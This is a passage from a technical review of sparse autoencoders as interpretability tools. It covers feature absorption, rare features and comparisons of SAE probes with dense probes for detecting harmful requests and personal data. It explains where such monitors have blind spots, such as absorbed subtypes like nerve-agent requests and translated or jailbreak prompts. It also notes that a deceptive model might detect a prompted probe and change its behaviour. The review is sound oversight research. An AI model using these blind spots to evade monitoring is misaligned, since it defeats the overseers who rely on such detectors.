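Bhalla and colleagues could partly undo the fragmentation by grouping latents by how often they are active together. They also looked for latents that are rarely active together, because latents for different parts of the same curve exclude each other. Without using labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as a group nobody had been looking for, about measurement error in scientific texts. They consider this grouping an unreliable workaround because many latents respond to more than one thing.

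### Feature absorption

A latent can miss part of a concept even when the concept has the right shape. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this with spelling. The word "short" starts with S, so when a model that represents both the word and its first letter reads "short", its activations contain a direction for each. Call the direction for "starts with S" f₁ and the direction for "short" f₂, and suppose they are at right angles and have length 1.

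An SAE with one latent for each would have both active on "short", at a cost of 2λ. It can get the same reconstruction more cheaply by making two changes:

- the decoder direction for the "short" latent becomes f₂ + f₁, so that this latent supplies both facts
- the encoder for the "starts with S" latent subtracts f₂, so that its score on "short" is 1 − 1 = 0

The general latent still responds to "sand" and "seven", but not to "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. They write δ for how far the SAE has made the two changes, from 0 to 1, and show that the reconstruction is perfect for every δ. The average penalty from the two latents is

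λ × [p₁₀ + (2 − δ) × p₁₁]

where p₁₁ is the share of tokens that are "short" and p₁₀ is the share of other tokens that start with S. Suppose 1,000 of every 10,000 tokens start with S and 10 of these are "short". The latents add up to 1,010 without absorption and 1,000 with it. Training lowers the loss, so it favours absorption.

The calculation leaves out the rule that decoder directions have length 1. The direction f₂ + f₁ has length √2, so the SAE has to shorten it and raise the latent's activation from 1 to 1.41. With absorption, the sparsity penalty on each "short" is then 1.41λ, still less than the 2λ without it.

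Absorption can affect even rare words. A sparse risk score drops a rare variable because the variable's small average benefit is less than the fixed penalty for including it. The average benefit of absorbing a rare word, a lower sparsity penalty, is also small, but absorption doesn't worsen reconstruction, so nothing outweighs the benefit.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training SAEs on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When a specific feature occurred only together with a general one, the general feature's latent stopped responding to the combination. Even when the specific feature came with the general one only 95% of the time, the latent's value on the combination was 0.67, compared with 1 when the general feature occurred alone. When the general feature's strength varied, its latent dropped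 to 0.22 on a typical combination and to 0 on weaker ones.

The team then examined hundreds of published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. In one of them, the latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81 but was inactive on "short", where a latent for variants of that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with that of a dense probe for S, about a fifth of the general latent's similarity. But its activation on "short" was about five times as strong as the general latent's on other S words, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

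Switching off the "short" latent affected the model's tendency to name the right first letter far more than switching off any other latent. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the part of the latent that pointed along the probe's direction. The model was therefore using the information that the general latent did not show.

### An alarm that misses its worst cases

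Absorption errors are systematic because they depend on the input's meaning, not on chance. The general latent can miss "short" every time, and testing more sentences with the word would then only repeat the result. The errors occur on subtypes that have their own latents.

For example, an overseer might use a latent for "dangerous request" as an alarm. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 messages are dangerous and 50 of those ask about nerve agents. If a separate latent for nerve agents absorbs the general one, the alarm activates only on the other 950 dangerous messages. It has 95% recall and no false alarms, but it misses every request about nerve agents, the subtype that the SAE represents most precisely. It might still catch a dangerous subtype that is too rare to have its own latent.

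The usual way of labelling latents wouldn't reveal this, because researchers look at the inputs that activate a latent most, and these would all be dangerous requests. Chanin and colleagues point out that the more rigorous studies mostly measure precision and rarely measure recall.

Their absorption rate is close to a direct measure of blind spots:

absorption rate = number of absorbed tokens / number of tokens that the dense probe gets right

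A token counts as absorbed if all the main latents for its first letter are inactive, the dense probe classifies it correctly, and one other latent is mainly responsible for the model's spelling. The first two conditions match the first two findings needed to establish a blind spot, which are that the constrained tool misses a concept and the matched baseline detects it. The team found absorption in every SAE it tested on a language model. Single latents did not match the probe's average F1 score in any SAE. The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it leaves out cases where the main latent is weakly active or several latents share the absorbed information.

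Karvonen and colleagues included these cases when they measured absorption in more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in one. Over the same range, reconstructions generally improved, as did a language model's accuracy at predicting a latent's activity from a written description. Someone who chose a dictionary by these two scores would therefore tend to get one with more absorption. Allowing more active latents per token reduces absorption but often makes the latents harder for people to interpret.

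All of these measurements concern first letters, where the right answer is undisputed. But spelling is an extreme case, because every word has a first letter and many words have their own latent. A concept with fewer subtypes might be affected less. Finding out how many harmful requests an alarm would miss requires detection tests on such requests.

### Infrequent features

An SAE may also have no latent for a rare concept, but the sparsity penalty is not directly to blame. Consider a feature of strength m at right angles to everything else. If it has its own latent with value a, the loss on an input that contains it is (m − a)² + λa. The best value is a = m − λ/2, and having the latent lowers the loss on that input by

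(m − λ/2)²

How often a feature occurs doesn't affect whether it is worth including, because the SAE's penalty applies only when the latent is active. A feature stronger than λ/2 is worth including even if it is rare.

Frequency matters because the dictionary has a limited number of latents. Training favors features with a larger average benefit, which is their frequency times (m − λ/2)². A rare feature can then lose its place to a finer distinction within a common concept, much as the bulging-trench feature would under a hard cap on features.

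Rare features also take longer to learn. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, analyse how fast the decoder's directions improve. For an isolated feature that is active on a share ρ of inputs, ordinary gradient descent reduces the error in proportion to

e^(−ηρt)

where η is the learning rate and t is time. A feature that is a thousand times rarer needs a thousand times as long. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as word frequencies roughly are, the slowest of 16,384 directions takes at least 16,384 times as long as the fastest. Adam, the optimiser that many SAEs use, helps, but under simplified conditions the ratio is still at least 128.

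There is little evidence from real models. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared SAE latents with attributes that people had labelled in bird photographs. They found the latents that best matched "purple underparts", a rare attribute, and looked at the four images that activated these latents most. None of the birds had purple underparts. They concluded that the attribute was too rare for the SAE to learn a latent for it.

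This is a single example, and the SAE had only 256 latents for the dataset's 312 attributes, so it would have lacked latents for some attributes even if all of them had been common. Klotz and colleagues also trained linear probes on the same image data, and the SAEs' average match stayed well below that of the probes. But the published averages don't show whether a probe could detect purple underparts, so the example doesn't establish a blind spot.

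The study also found mismatches unrelated to rarity. A latent matched to "sports ball" was most active on four tennis scenes, one with no visible ball. Latents matched to orange upperparts also responded to birds with orange underparts. Someone using a latent like the sports-ball one to look for a hazard would get false alarms from the setting where the hazard usually appears.

Vafaii and colleagues designed an SAE called BeFOND to deal with slow learning. It divides out the effect of frequency when it updates the dictionary, so that under idealised conditions rare and common features improve at the same rate. It also replaces the one-step encoder used in standard ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, where each latent depends on a single weighted sum of the activations. The team proves that such a latent can't give the exact probability that a feature is present if the feature's direction partly overlaps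 with another's.

The team gives the example of a wet lawn, which rain or a sprinkler could have caused. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes the more likely cause, and the lawn is now only weak evidence that the sprinkler was on. BeFOND makes this kind of adjustment over several steps, in which active latents suppress others with overlapping directions. This could make the SAE less likely to confuse a rare hazard with a common concept that has a similar direction.

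Averages can hide such confusion. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) measures the interaction between two latents by multiplying the overlap between their directions, how often both are active, and the average product of their values when they are. Two latents that interact strongly on one input in 10,000 can therefore get the same score as two that interact a hundredth as strongly on one input in 100.

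On artificial data with 16,384 known features and the same number of latents, BeFOND detected the rarest quarter of the features better than every SAE it was compared with. On Gemma-2-2B with 524,288 latents, a classifier using one BeFOND latent averaged 78.9% accuracy over 113 tasks, against 77.4% for the best standard SAE trained on the same amount of text. The differences were smaller when the classifiers could use five latents. Only the test on artificial data separated rare features from common ones, so BeFOND's advantage on rare concepts has not been tested in real language models. Its repeated steps also require more computation.

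### Nested dictionaries

The Matryoshka SAE is the design in which absorption hardly grew with size. It arranges its dictionary in nested groups and has to reconstruct the activations with each group, from the smallest to the largest. General concepts tend to end up in the smallest group because they are useful for the most inputs.

A simplified version of the "short" example suggests why this helps. Suppose there are two groups of latents, with "starts with S" in the small group and "short" only in the large one, and the loss averages the two groups' reconstruction errors. If the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short", the small group reconstructs neither direction and its squared error is 2. If the latent is active, the error is 1. Absorption therefore adds 0.5 to the average error but reduces the penalty by only 0.59λ, so it now lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 0.85.

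The protection depends on the two latents being in different groups. If a dangerous subtype is common enough that its latent is in the smallest group along with the general one, every reconstruction can use both, and training again rewards absorption.

In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the Matryoshka SAE had the best absorption scores when between 40 and 200 latents were active, and it was best at detecting concepts with a single latent. It reconstructed activations somewhat less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK, so developers who compared designs only by reconstruction error would have rejected it.

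The advantage may not carry over to every model. Klotz and colleagues edited photographs to remove one object, such as an umbrella, and checked whether the latents matched to that object stopped activating. On this test, Matryoshka SAEs scored lower overall than the other designs when applied to CLIP's activations. The test doesn't measure absorption, so the two results are compatible, but a design that represents spelling well doesn't necessarily represent objects well.

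### Recovering what a latent misses

Absorption moves information to another latent without destroying it. In the calculation by Chanin and colleagues, the reconstruction stays perfect, and in their experiment on "short", they found the missing information in a specific latent. A classifier that uses every latent in the dictionary could therefore still detect that the word starts with S, but a person or monitor relying on the general latent alone would miss it.

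Klotz and colleagues found that small groups of latents consistently matched people's labels better than single latents did. They built groups of up to three latents and treated an attribute as present if any latent in the group was active. Each new latent had to account for examples that the previous ones had missed. For the alarm, an overseer could combine the latent for dangerous requests with the one for nerve agents.

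Finding all the latents to add is difficult. One could look for decoder directions similar to the general concept's, but the "short" latent had a similarity of only 0.12. That still stands out in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative. But the team's threshold for absorption is only 0.025. If directions were random, more than a tenth of the latents in a 16,000-latent dictionary would exceed it by chance, so the team also measures each latent's effect on the model's output.

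That procedure also needs a dense probe, which must be trained on labelled examples of the general concept. Anyone with those examples can use the probe itself as the alarm, though the SAE would still help explain an alarm by showing which specific latents were active. A method that needs no labels would be more useful for hazards that nobody has listed. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for latents whose encoder and decoder directions differ, because absorption changes the two differently, but other causes can produce the same pattern.

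If a feature has no latent, its direction remains in the reconstruction error, x − x̂, which an overseer could monitor for unusual values. Monitoring the error would not reveal absorption, because the reconstruction is complete in that case.

### Dictionaries that find blind spots in other models

SAEs can also reveal omissions that people would otherwise miss. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) used an SAE with 32,000 latents to look for concepts that were much rarer or more common in pictures from four image generators than in real photographs. For example, bird feeders and DVD discs appeared too rarely in the generated pictures, while palm trees appeared too often.

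Unlike a checklist, this comparison doesn't require anyone to suspect bird feeders in advance. The image generators had no legibility constraint, so the result is also evidence that unconstrained models have gaps. But the comparison covers only concepts for which the SAE has a latent. If the SAE had no latent for bird feeders, it would detect none in either set of pictures, and the two sets would appear to match.

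## Sparse autoencoder features as monitors for harmful requests and private data

Researchers have built detectors of harmful requests and personal data to test how much the gaps in SAE latents matter for oversight. They train a sparse probe on the SAE's latents and, as a matched baseline, a dense probe on the language model's activations. They train both probes on the same labelled examples and compare them on new text.

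### Dense and sparse probes

A dense probe estimates the probability that a text belongs to some category:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, w is a learned list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. A sparse probe has the same form, but its inputs are k latents. Researchers usually pick the latents h_j whose averages differ most between the two categories in the training data:

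|mean of h_j over harmful prompts − mean of h_j over harmless prompts|

With k = 1, the probe is a single latent with a threshold, and even with k = 20, a person can look through all 20 of its inputs.

The encoder computes the latents from the activations, so the latents can't contain any information about the prompt that the activations lack. A sparse probe can do better than a probe on the activations only if its inductive bias leads it to a better rule. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why they expected this. Some patterns in the training data are noise and predict nothing in new examples. Others are spurious cues, which work on new examples from the same source but fail elsewhere. With enough data, a probe ignores the noise, so its performance elsewhere depends on how much it relies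 on spurious cues.

The team assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, each represented by one latent or a small group of latents. If so, a probe limited to a few latents would use those concepts, while a dense probe could also pick up many faint spurious cues.

However, the selection rule could work against latents for rare hazards. Suppose 50 of 1,000 dangerous messages are about nerve agents, and one latent has the value 1 on those 50 and 0 on everything else. Its average is 0.05 higher on dangerous messages than on harmless ones. A latent with the value 0.2 on half of the dangerous messages and 0 on everything else would rank higher, because its averages differ by 0.1. A short list may therefore leave out the nerve-agent latent, even if absorption has stopped the more general latent from responding to nerve-agent messages.

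### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

Smith and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, a chat model from Google, to detect harmful requests. They labeled each request without regard to the reply, so a request counted as harmful even if the model complied.

The 4,046 training prompts came from a public set of harmful requests and a public set of ordinary instructions. The team added jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's refusals) to some harmful requests and placed some alarming text inside harmless tasks. The 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts came from other sources and used jailbreaks and harmless tasks not found in the training set.

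The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training prompts and above 0.999 on the out-of-distribution ones, so it almost always ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one. No single latent could fit the training set. A sparse probe with about 20 latents fitted it and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

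The first SAEs had been trained on ordinary text, so the team trained them further on chat conversations. This closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Smith and colleagues also note that dense probes outperformed SAE probes in a parallel Apollo Research study on detecting deceptive behaviour.

This result nearly meets the test for a blind spot. A developer who checked the 20-latent probe only on familiar kinds of prompt would have seen an excellent score, and the dense probe shows that the activations contained enough information to do better. But the published scores are averages over all the prompts, so they don't show whether the sparse probe missed particular kinds of harmful request or mostly raised false alarms about harmless text, which also lowers AUC.

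### What the reconstruction leaves out

The sparse probe might have failed only because it used too few latents. To check this, Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which combines every active latent. It scored 0.002 lower than the probe on the original activations for new prompts similar to the training prompts, and 0.048 lower for out-of-distribution prompts. With the SAE trained further on chat, the out-of-distribution drop was 0.039. The original probe misordered fewer than one in 1,000 pairs of prompts, so a drop of 0.048 means that the probe on the reconstruction misordered about one in 20.

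The team concluded that the SAE discards relevant information. The result is the most direct evidence that the SAE itself, and not just the short list of latents, can weaken a monitor. But the reconstruction may still contain the information and represent it less strongly, so that training settles on a direction that works only for familiar prompts. Training a probe on reconstructions of the out-of-distribution prompts would help distinguish the two explanations. If the probe did well on further prompts of that kind, the information would still be there.

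An SAE can lose a lot of information while its reconstruction looks excellent. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to a few extremely large activations, which cause most of the variance to lie along a single direction. If that direction accounts for a share w₁ of the variance, then

unexplained overall = w₁ × unexplained along it + (1 − w₁) × unexplained elsewhere

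SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so it adds almost nothing to the total error. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, all other directions together make up only about 0.11% of the variance. An SAE that failed to explain 33% of this remainder still explained 99.96% of the total variance.

The distortion is smaller in Gemma 2 9B, the model that DeepMind used. Delisle and Tan put the dominant direction's share there at 70%, so the overall figure would understate the error in the other directions by a factor of about three. They partly corrected the problem by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. This reduced the error in the other directions by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% in the other models they tested. They didn't test whether the missing variance includes information about hazards.

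Smith and colleagues suspect a mix of causes for the sparse probes' results. Harmful intent may combine many concepts, in which case no small set of features would capture it, even in a perfect SAE. The SAE may also lack some of the relevant concepts or represent them badly, for instance because of absorption or poorly suited encoder boundaries.

### Tests on 113 tasks

Harmful intent might just be a task that SAEs handle badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they picked whichever of five kinds of dense classifier did best on validation data. They then picked again with sparse SAE probes added to the options, and compared the scores of the two picks on separate test data. The difference measures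 how much a developer would gain from having an SAE.

With plenty of data, this procedure picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The team expected sparsity to help more under difficult conditions, so they tested as few as two training examples, categories that made up only 5% of the data, and wrong labels on up to half of the examples. The SAEs did not improve the average score in any of these conditions, though they sometimes helped on individual tasks. Most peripheral hazards are also much rarer than 5%.

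Kantamneni and colleagues changed the test prompts on eight tasks, for example by translating them. Dense probes generally held up better than probes on sparse autoencoder latents. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and a single latent did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. When the team translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

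This latent's automatically written description, "mentions of living rooms", doesn't reveal the limitation. A monitor that used a similar latent for a weapon could miss requests in French even though the latent's label suggested that it covered them. The team also removed latents whose descriptions seemed irrelevant to the task. This raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two datasets, much less than the probes had lost on the changed prompts, so spurious latents were not the main cause of the loss.

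The comparison may somewhat favour dense probes because every method used the same layer of the model. In the discussion of *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels's summary of the study, a reader pointed out that another layer might represent a concept with only a few features. A dense probe can make up for a poor choice of layer by combining many weak signals, which a sparse probe can't do. The person who replied agreed but doubted that it would make a big difference.

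### Reading every token or only the last

Tillman and Mossing (2025), two researchers at OpenAI, reported a more favourable result for SAEs in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. Using a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with about 512,000 latents, they tested probes on several tasks, including detecting harassment and violence in 2,610 expert-labelled passages. On passages from the same source, sparse probes generally beat dense ones, although they used up to 1,000 latents. For harassment, even probes with ten latents were competitive when training data was plentiful.

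The advantage didn't last when the test passages were in other languages or another format. The team trained probes on English and tested them on other languages, and trained them on single messages and tested them on longer conversations. In two of the four comparisons, sparse probes transferred worse than dense probes that had done equally well on familiar passages. The change of language caused the problem, which fits with the living-room latent. The test sets were small, with 149 cases of harassment and 222 of violence before the team split them by language or format.

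The sparse probes also had an advantage unrelated to sparsity. They used each latent's highest value anywhere in the passage, while the dense probes used only the activations at the last token. In earlier tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, sparse probes that used the highest values beat dense last-token probes on 19.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.2% when both used the last token. The 19.6% fell to 8.7% once the dense methods included an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. Tillman and Mossing didn't include an attention probe, so part of the benefit they found may come from using activations from the whole passage.

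Tillman and Mossing got better results with a different method. They added a question to the end of the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a dense probe on the activations that followed. This "prompted probe" transferred at least as well as the ordinary dense probe in all four comparisons. However, it requires more computation, and they warn that a deceptive model might detect the question and change its behaviour. A probe that reads activations from the model's normal work adds no question for the model to detect.

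### When dense probes fail too

Dense probes don't always transfer well. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that Gemma 2 recognises whether it can answer a question. They trained probes on questions about short passages, some of which didn't contain the answer. On this dataset, the dense probe was right about 90% of the time and the best single SAE latents about 80%.

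On other datasets, neither kind of probe was consistently better. Some latents matched the dense probe on another set of questions about passages. On questions about celebrities, where the answer depends on the model's own knowledge, the dense probe did badly and a few latents did considerably better. The search on the original training data had also missed latents that worked well on several of the other datasets. A search may therefore miss a latent that would help detect a hazard, and finding it may require labelled examples of a situation that the training data lack.

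Dense probes for harmful requests can also raise many false alarms. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), dense probes tested on an independent set of prompts flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The dense probe in the DeepMind test handled prompts of this kind almost perfectly, so a good result on one set of unfamiliar prompts doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

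A dense probe may also fail for a theoretical reason. A language model can represent more concepts than it has activations by giving them overlapping directions. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) show in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that a flat boundary can then separate a concept correctly in every combination that occurs in training but not in new ones. For example, if concept A always appears with B during training, a probe can learn to detect A partly through B and then make mistakes when A appears with C.

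Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known concepts. A method that inferred the active concepts separately for each input, using the true directions, was about 97% accurate on new combinations of concepts. When it had to learn the directions, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for the dense probe. With many more concepts, it failed to learn the directions well and was less accurate than the dense probe. Standard SAE latents gave no consistent advantage at any size.

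The cause is unclear. According to the conference version's abstract, it is the SAE's fast encoder, but the later text reports that replacing the encoder doesn't help because the dictionary's directions are wrong. Either way, the result suggests that a better sparse method could outperform dense probes on unfamiliar combinations, such as a known hazard in a new setting.

### Personal data in messages to Rakuten

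The best evidence in favour of SAE probes comes from a system in commercial use. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the detector the two companies built. Goodfire develops interpretability methods and has a commercial interest in showing that they work.

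Rakuten didn't want to train the detector on real messages because of customer privacy, so the team trained it on artificial messages in English and Japanese and tested it on real ones, which varied more in format and length. A second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message alongside the main model. The SAE turns Llama's activations into 32,768 latents, which a classifier uses to classify each token as one of the four kinds of personal data or none of them.

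Recall mattered most, because a missed address stays in the data. On the real messages, the SAE probes had higher recall than the dense probes, including attention probes, and their recall dropped less between artificial and real text. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, which Goodfire calls the first known business application of SAEs as a safeguard for language models.

Goodfire was surprised by the result and suggests four reasons for it:

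- The step from artificial to real messages may be larger than the changes in earlier studies.
- The SAE had only eight latents per activation, where earlier ones mostly had 32, and a larger dictionary may split concepts into pieces that transfer badly.
- The detector classified single tokens, while the earlier studies classified whole prompts.
- Much of the text was Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support.

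Some direct evidence supports the explanation about Japanese. On artificial data, the SAE probes did better than dense probes for Japanese and for mixed text, but not for English alone. Goodfire's SAE and its probes were both trained on Japanese text, so this result is consistent with the poor transfer from English to other languages in the earlier studies.

The evidence on dictionary size is mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues found that it made little difference to sparse probes. But Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that an SAE with about 262,000 latents did worse at detecting spam than one with 16,384. The larger SAE also had fewer latents active at a time, so its size may not be the reason.

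The choice of classifier may also have contributed. Goodfire used decision trees for its main SAE and dense probes, and a tree splits the data on one input at a time. This suits latents better than raw activations, because individual latents are more often meaningful on their own. Goodfire also tried logistic regression and kept the best classifier for each kind of input, but it doesn't say which data it used to choose. The classifier that performs best on familiar data may not perform best on new data. In *Speculative Probing* (2026), the dense probe with the highest score on one set of safety prompts fell from 80.5 to 69.0 on another set, where another probe scored 79.0. Decision trees can't explain the whole result, however, because the SAE probes also beat the attention probes, which don't use trees.

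A smaller language model the team had fine-tuned for the task found as many exact matches as the SAE probes, and did better when finding at least half of an item was enough. Goodfire argues that probes are still useful because adding new ones takes few resources and doesn't affect the existing ones. The case shows that SAE latents can monitor common, well-defined kinds of data well. It provides less evidence about rare hazards, because the team could include as many phone numbers and addresses as it wanted in the artificial messages.

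### Sparse classifiers and sparse autoencoders

Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority after their study. In the discussion that followed, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the sparse-probe experiments had not tested SAEs. In his view, they had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. He argued that even if an SAE split the activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a classifier based on a few of those concepts might generalise no better than a dense probe.

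One of the study's authors replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if dense probes can do it and SAEs can't. The author would have accepted a slightly worse result, but thought a large gap implies that the SAE didn't find the right concepts. The decision was also based on other failed applications and known defects such as absorption, the author added.

Marks's objection is convincing for the 20-latent probe, because a short list can fail even when every entry is accurate. It is weaker for the probe on the reconstruction, which had no limit on the number of latents. That probe differed from the baseline only in using the SAE, so its lower score is evidence about SAEs. The objection also matters less to an overseer, who needs to know whether a monitor based on a few readable latents will miss harmful requests, whatever the reason.

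Another reader suggested that the model's concept might differ slightly from the benchmark's, in which case an SAE that captured the model's concept faithfully would score worse at predicting people's labels. The reader proposed testing SAEs on the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it is about to refuse a request. That would be a fairer test of what an SAE reveals about a model, but a monitor for harmful requests still has to match people's judgement of harm.

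Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use what they understand. In earlier work, he and his colleagues started with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They identified the latents related to gender and removed their influence, without needing data that separated gender from profession. There is no obvious way to do this with a dense probe. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

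### Finding spurious cues in the training data

SAEs were more useful for checking the probes' training data. In an early version of their experiment, Smith and colleagues found that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless set included questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. They corrected this and other formatting differences before running the final tests.

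This undermines the original argument for sparse probes, because a spurious cue can have a clear latent of its own. Selecting latents by their average difference would have ranked the question-mark latent near the top. The sparse probe's advantage was that a person could recognise the problem and fix it.

The correction also helped the dense probe, which would probably have learned the same cue without it. The probe's near-perfect score therefore depended partly on an SAE, and the study may understate the value of SAEs for building monitors.

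Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in published datasets. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, a latent for punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT text more often ended in a full stop. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the output of a latent for bad grammar often differed from the labels. The team had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, this single latent did better than a dense probe trained on the faulty data.

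Dense probes could reveal the same flaws. The dense probe for AI-written text, when run on 2.8 million tokens of other text, responded most strongly to punctuation. But Kantamneni and Engels report that such cues were considerably easier to find with an SAE, because tools for browsing latents already exist. They also think the dense method could miss a cue that is only the second or third most important.

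### Comparisons from 2026

Later comparisons mostly favour dense probes when labels are available. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests on eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, dense probes averaged 95.6% accuracy and probes on a standard SAE's latents averaged 94.6%. On a much smaller model, both averaged 92.2%. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) found that an SAE probe for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was less accurate than a dense probe but easier to interpret, because only a few of its weights were large.

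*SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations, so the true features are known. Dense probes detected them with an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. But the probes covered only the 4,096 most frequent features, so the comparison doesn't show how well either method detects rare ones.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) review 138 studies and attribute part of the disagreement about classification to the choice of baseline. Some positive results compare SAE probes only with dense probes on the last token, and adding attention probes to the comparison reduces the SAE probes' advantage. They caution that explaining all the differences would require studies that use the same model, data, feature-selection method and classifier.

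Wu and Wei (2026) say in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, a paper from Anthropic, that probes on activations have become a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time. They trained probes on 20 models with up to a million labels and found that error falls predictably as the model size and the number of labels increase. This suggests that a developer with many labelled examples has little reason to accept the information loss of an SAE, at least for hazards that the labels cover.

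### Hazards with few labels or none

Few labelled examples exist of the hazards that matter most here. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on one to ten examples of spam. When they used 1,750 ordinary emails, rather than only as many as there were spam examples, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate rose by an average of 9 percentage points across the five best probes. Plentiful normal data can therefore partly make up for a lack of dangerous examples. But recall fell by 3 points when they tested the probes on text messages, and spam is a much simpler concept than a model hiding its intentions.

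SAEs have a clearer advantage when there are no examples of the hazard. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tested detectors that learn only from safe prompts and flag whatever looks unusual. For models with at least 8 billion parameters, giving one such detector the SAE's latents instead of the raw activations raised its average AUC from 0.692 to 0.806. When comparing a harmless prompt with an unsafe one, that detector still ranks the harmless one as more suspicious about a fifth of the time, so it would be better suited to choosing messages for people to review than to blocking them automatically.

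## Language models with most weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the language model itself simpler, rather than use a sparse autoencoder to describe a finished one. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections for a person to trace. But if this constraint keeps the model from learning something rare, no interpretability tool can find it in the model.

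### How the training works

The models learn to predict the next token in Python code. After every training step, the procedure keeps the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the others to zero. All weights are allowed to be non-zero at the start, and the number allowed then falls steadily, usually over the first half of training. The models also have a dense table of which tokens tend to follow which, so the few remaining weights don't have to store common pairs.

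A circuit is the part of a model that performs a particular task. It consists of nodes, such as neurons, and edges, the non-zero weights that connect them. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks that each offer two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They then found the circuit for each task by pruning:

- They attached a switch to every node. A node that is off keeps its average value from the training data, whatever the input.
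- They trained the switches, but not the weights, to keep errors on the task low while leaving few nodes on.
- They took the smallest set of nodes that reached a fixed loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar average loss on ordinary code. Switching off only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on those nodes.

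The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. From this circuit, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with a single bracket. The prediction was right, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

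### Trading capability for smaller circuits

If a model's total size stays the same, allowing fewer non-zero weights makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions. The wider model has more possible positions for each non-zero weight and fewer connections per neuron. With N possible positions and L non-zero weights, recording which positions are in use takes roughly L × log₂ N bits. Doubling the width quadruples the number of positions in a matrix, which adds about two bits per non-zero weight.

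Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, found a similar trade-off when they limited activations instead of weights. They trained 35 small models on children's stories and fitted the formula

loss = 1.70 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

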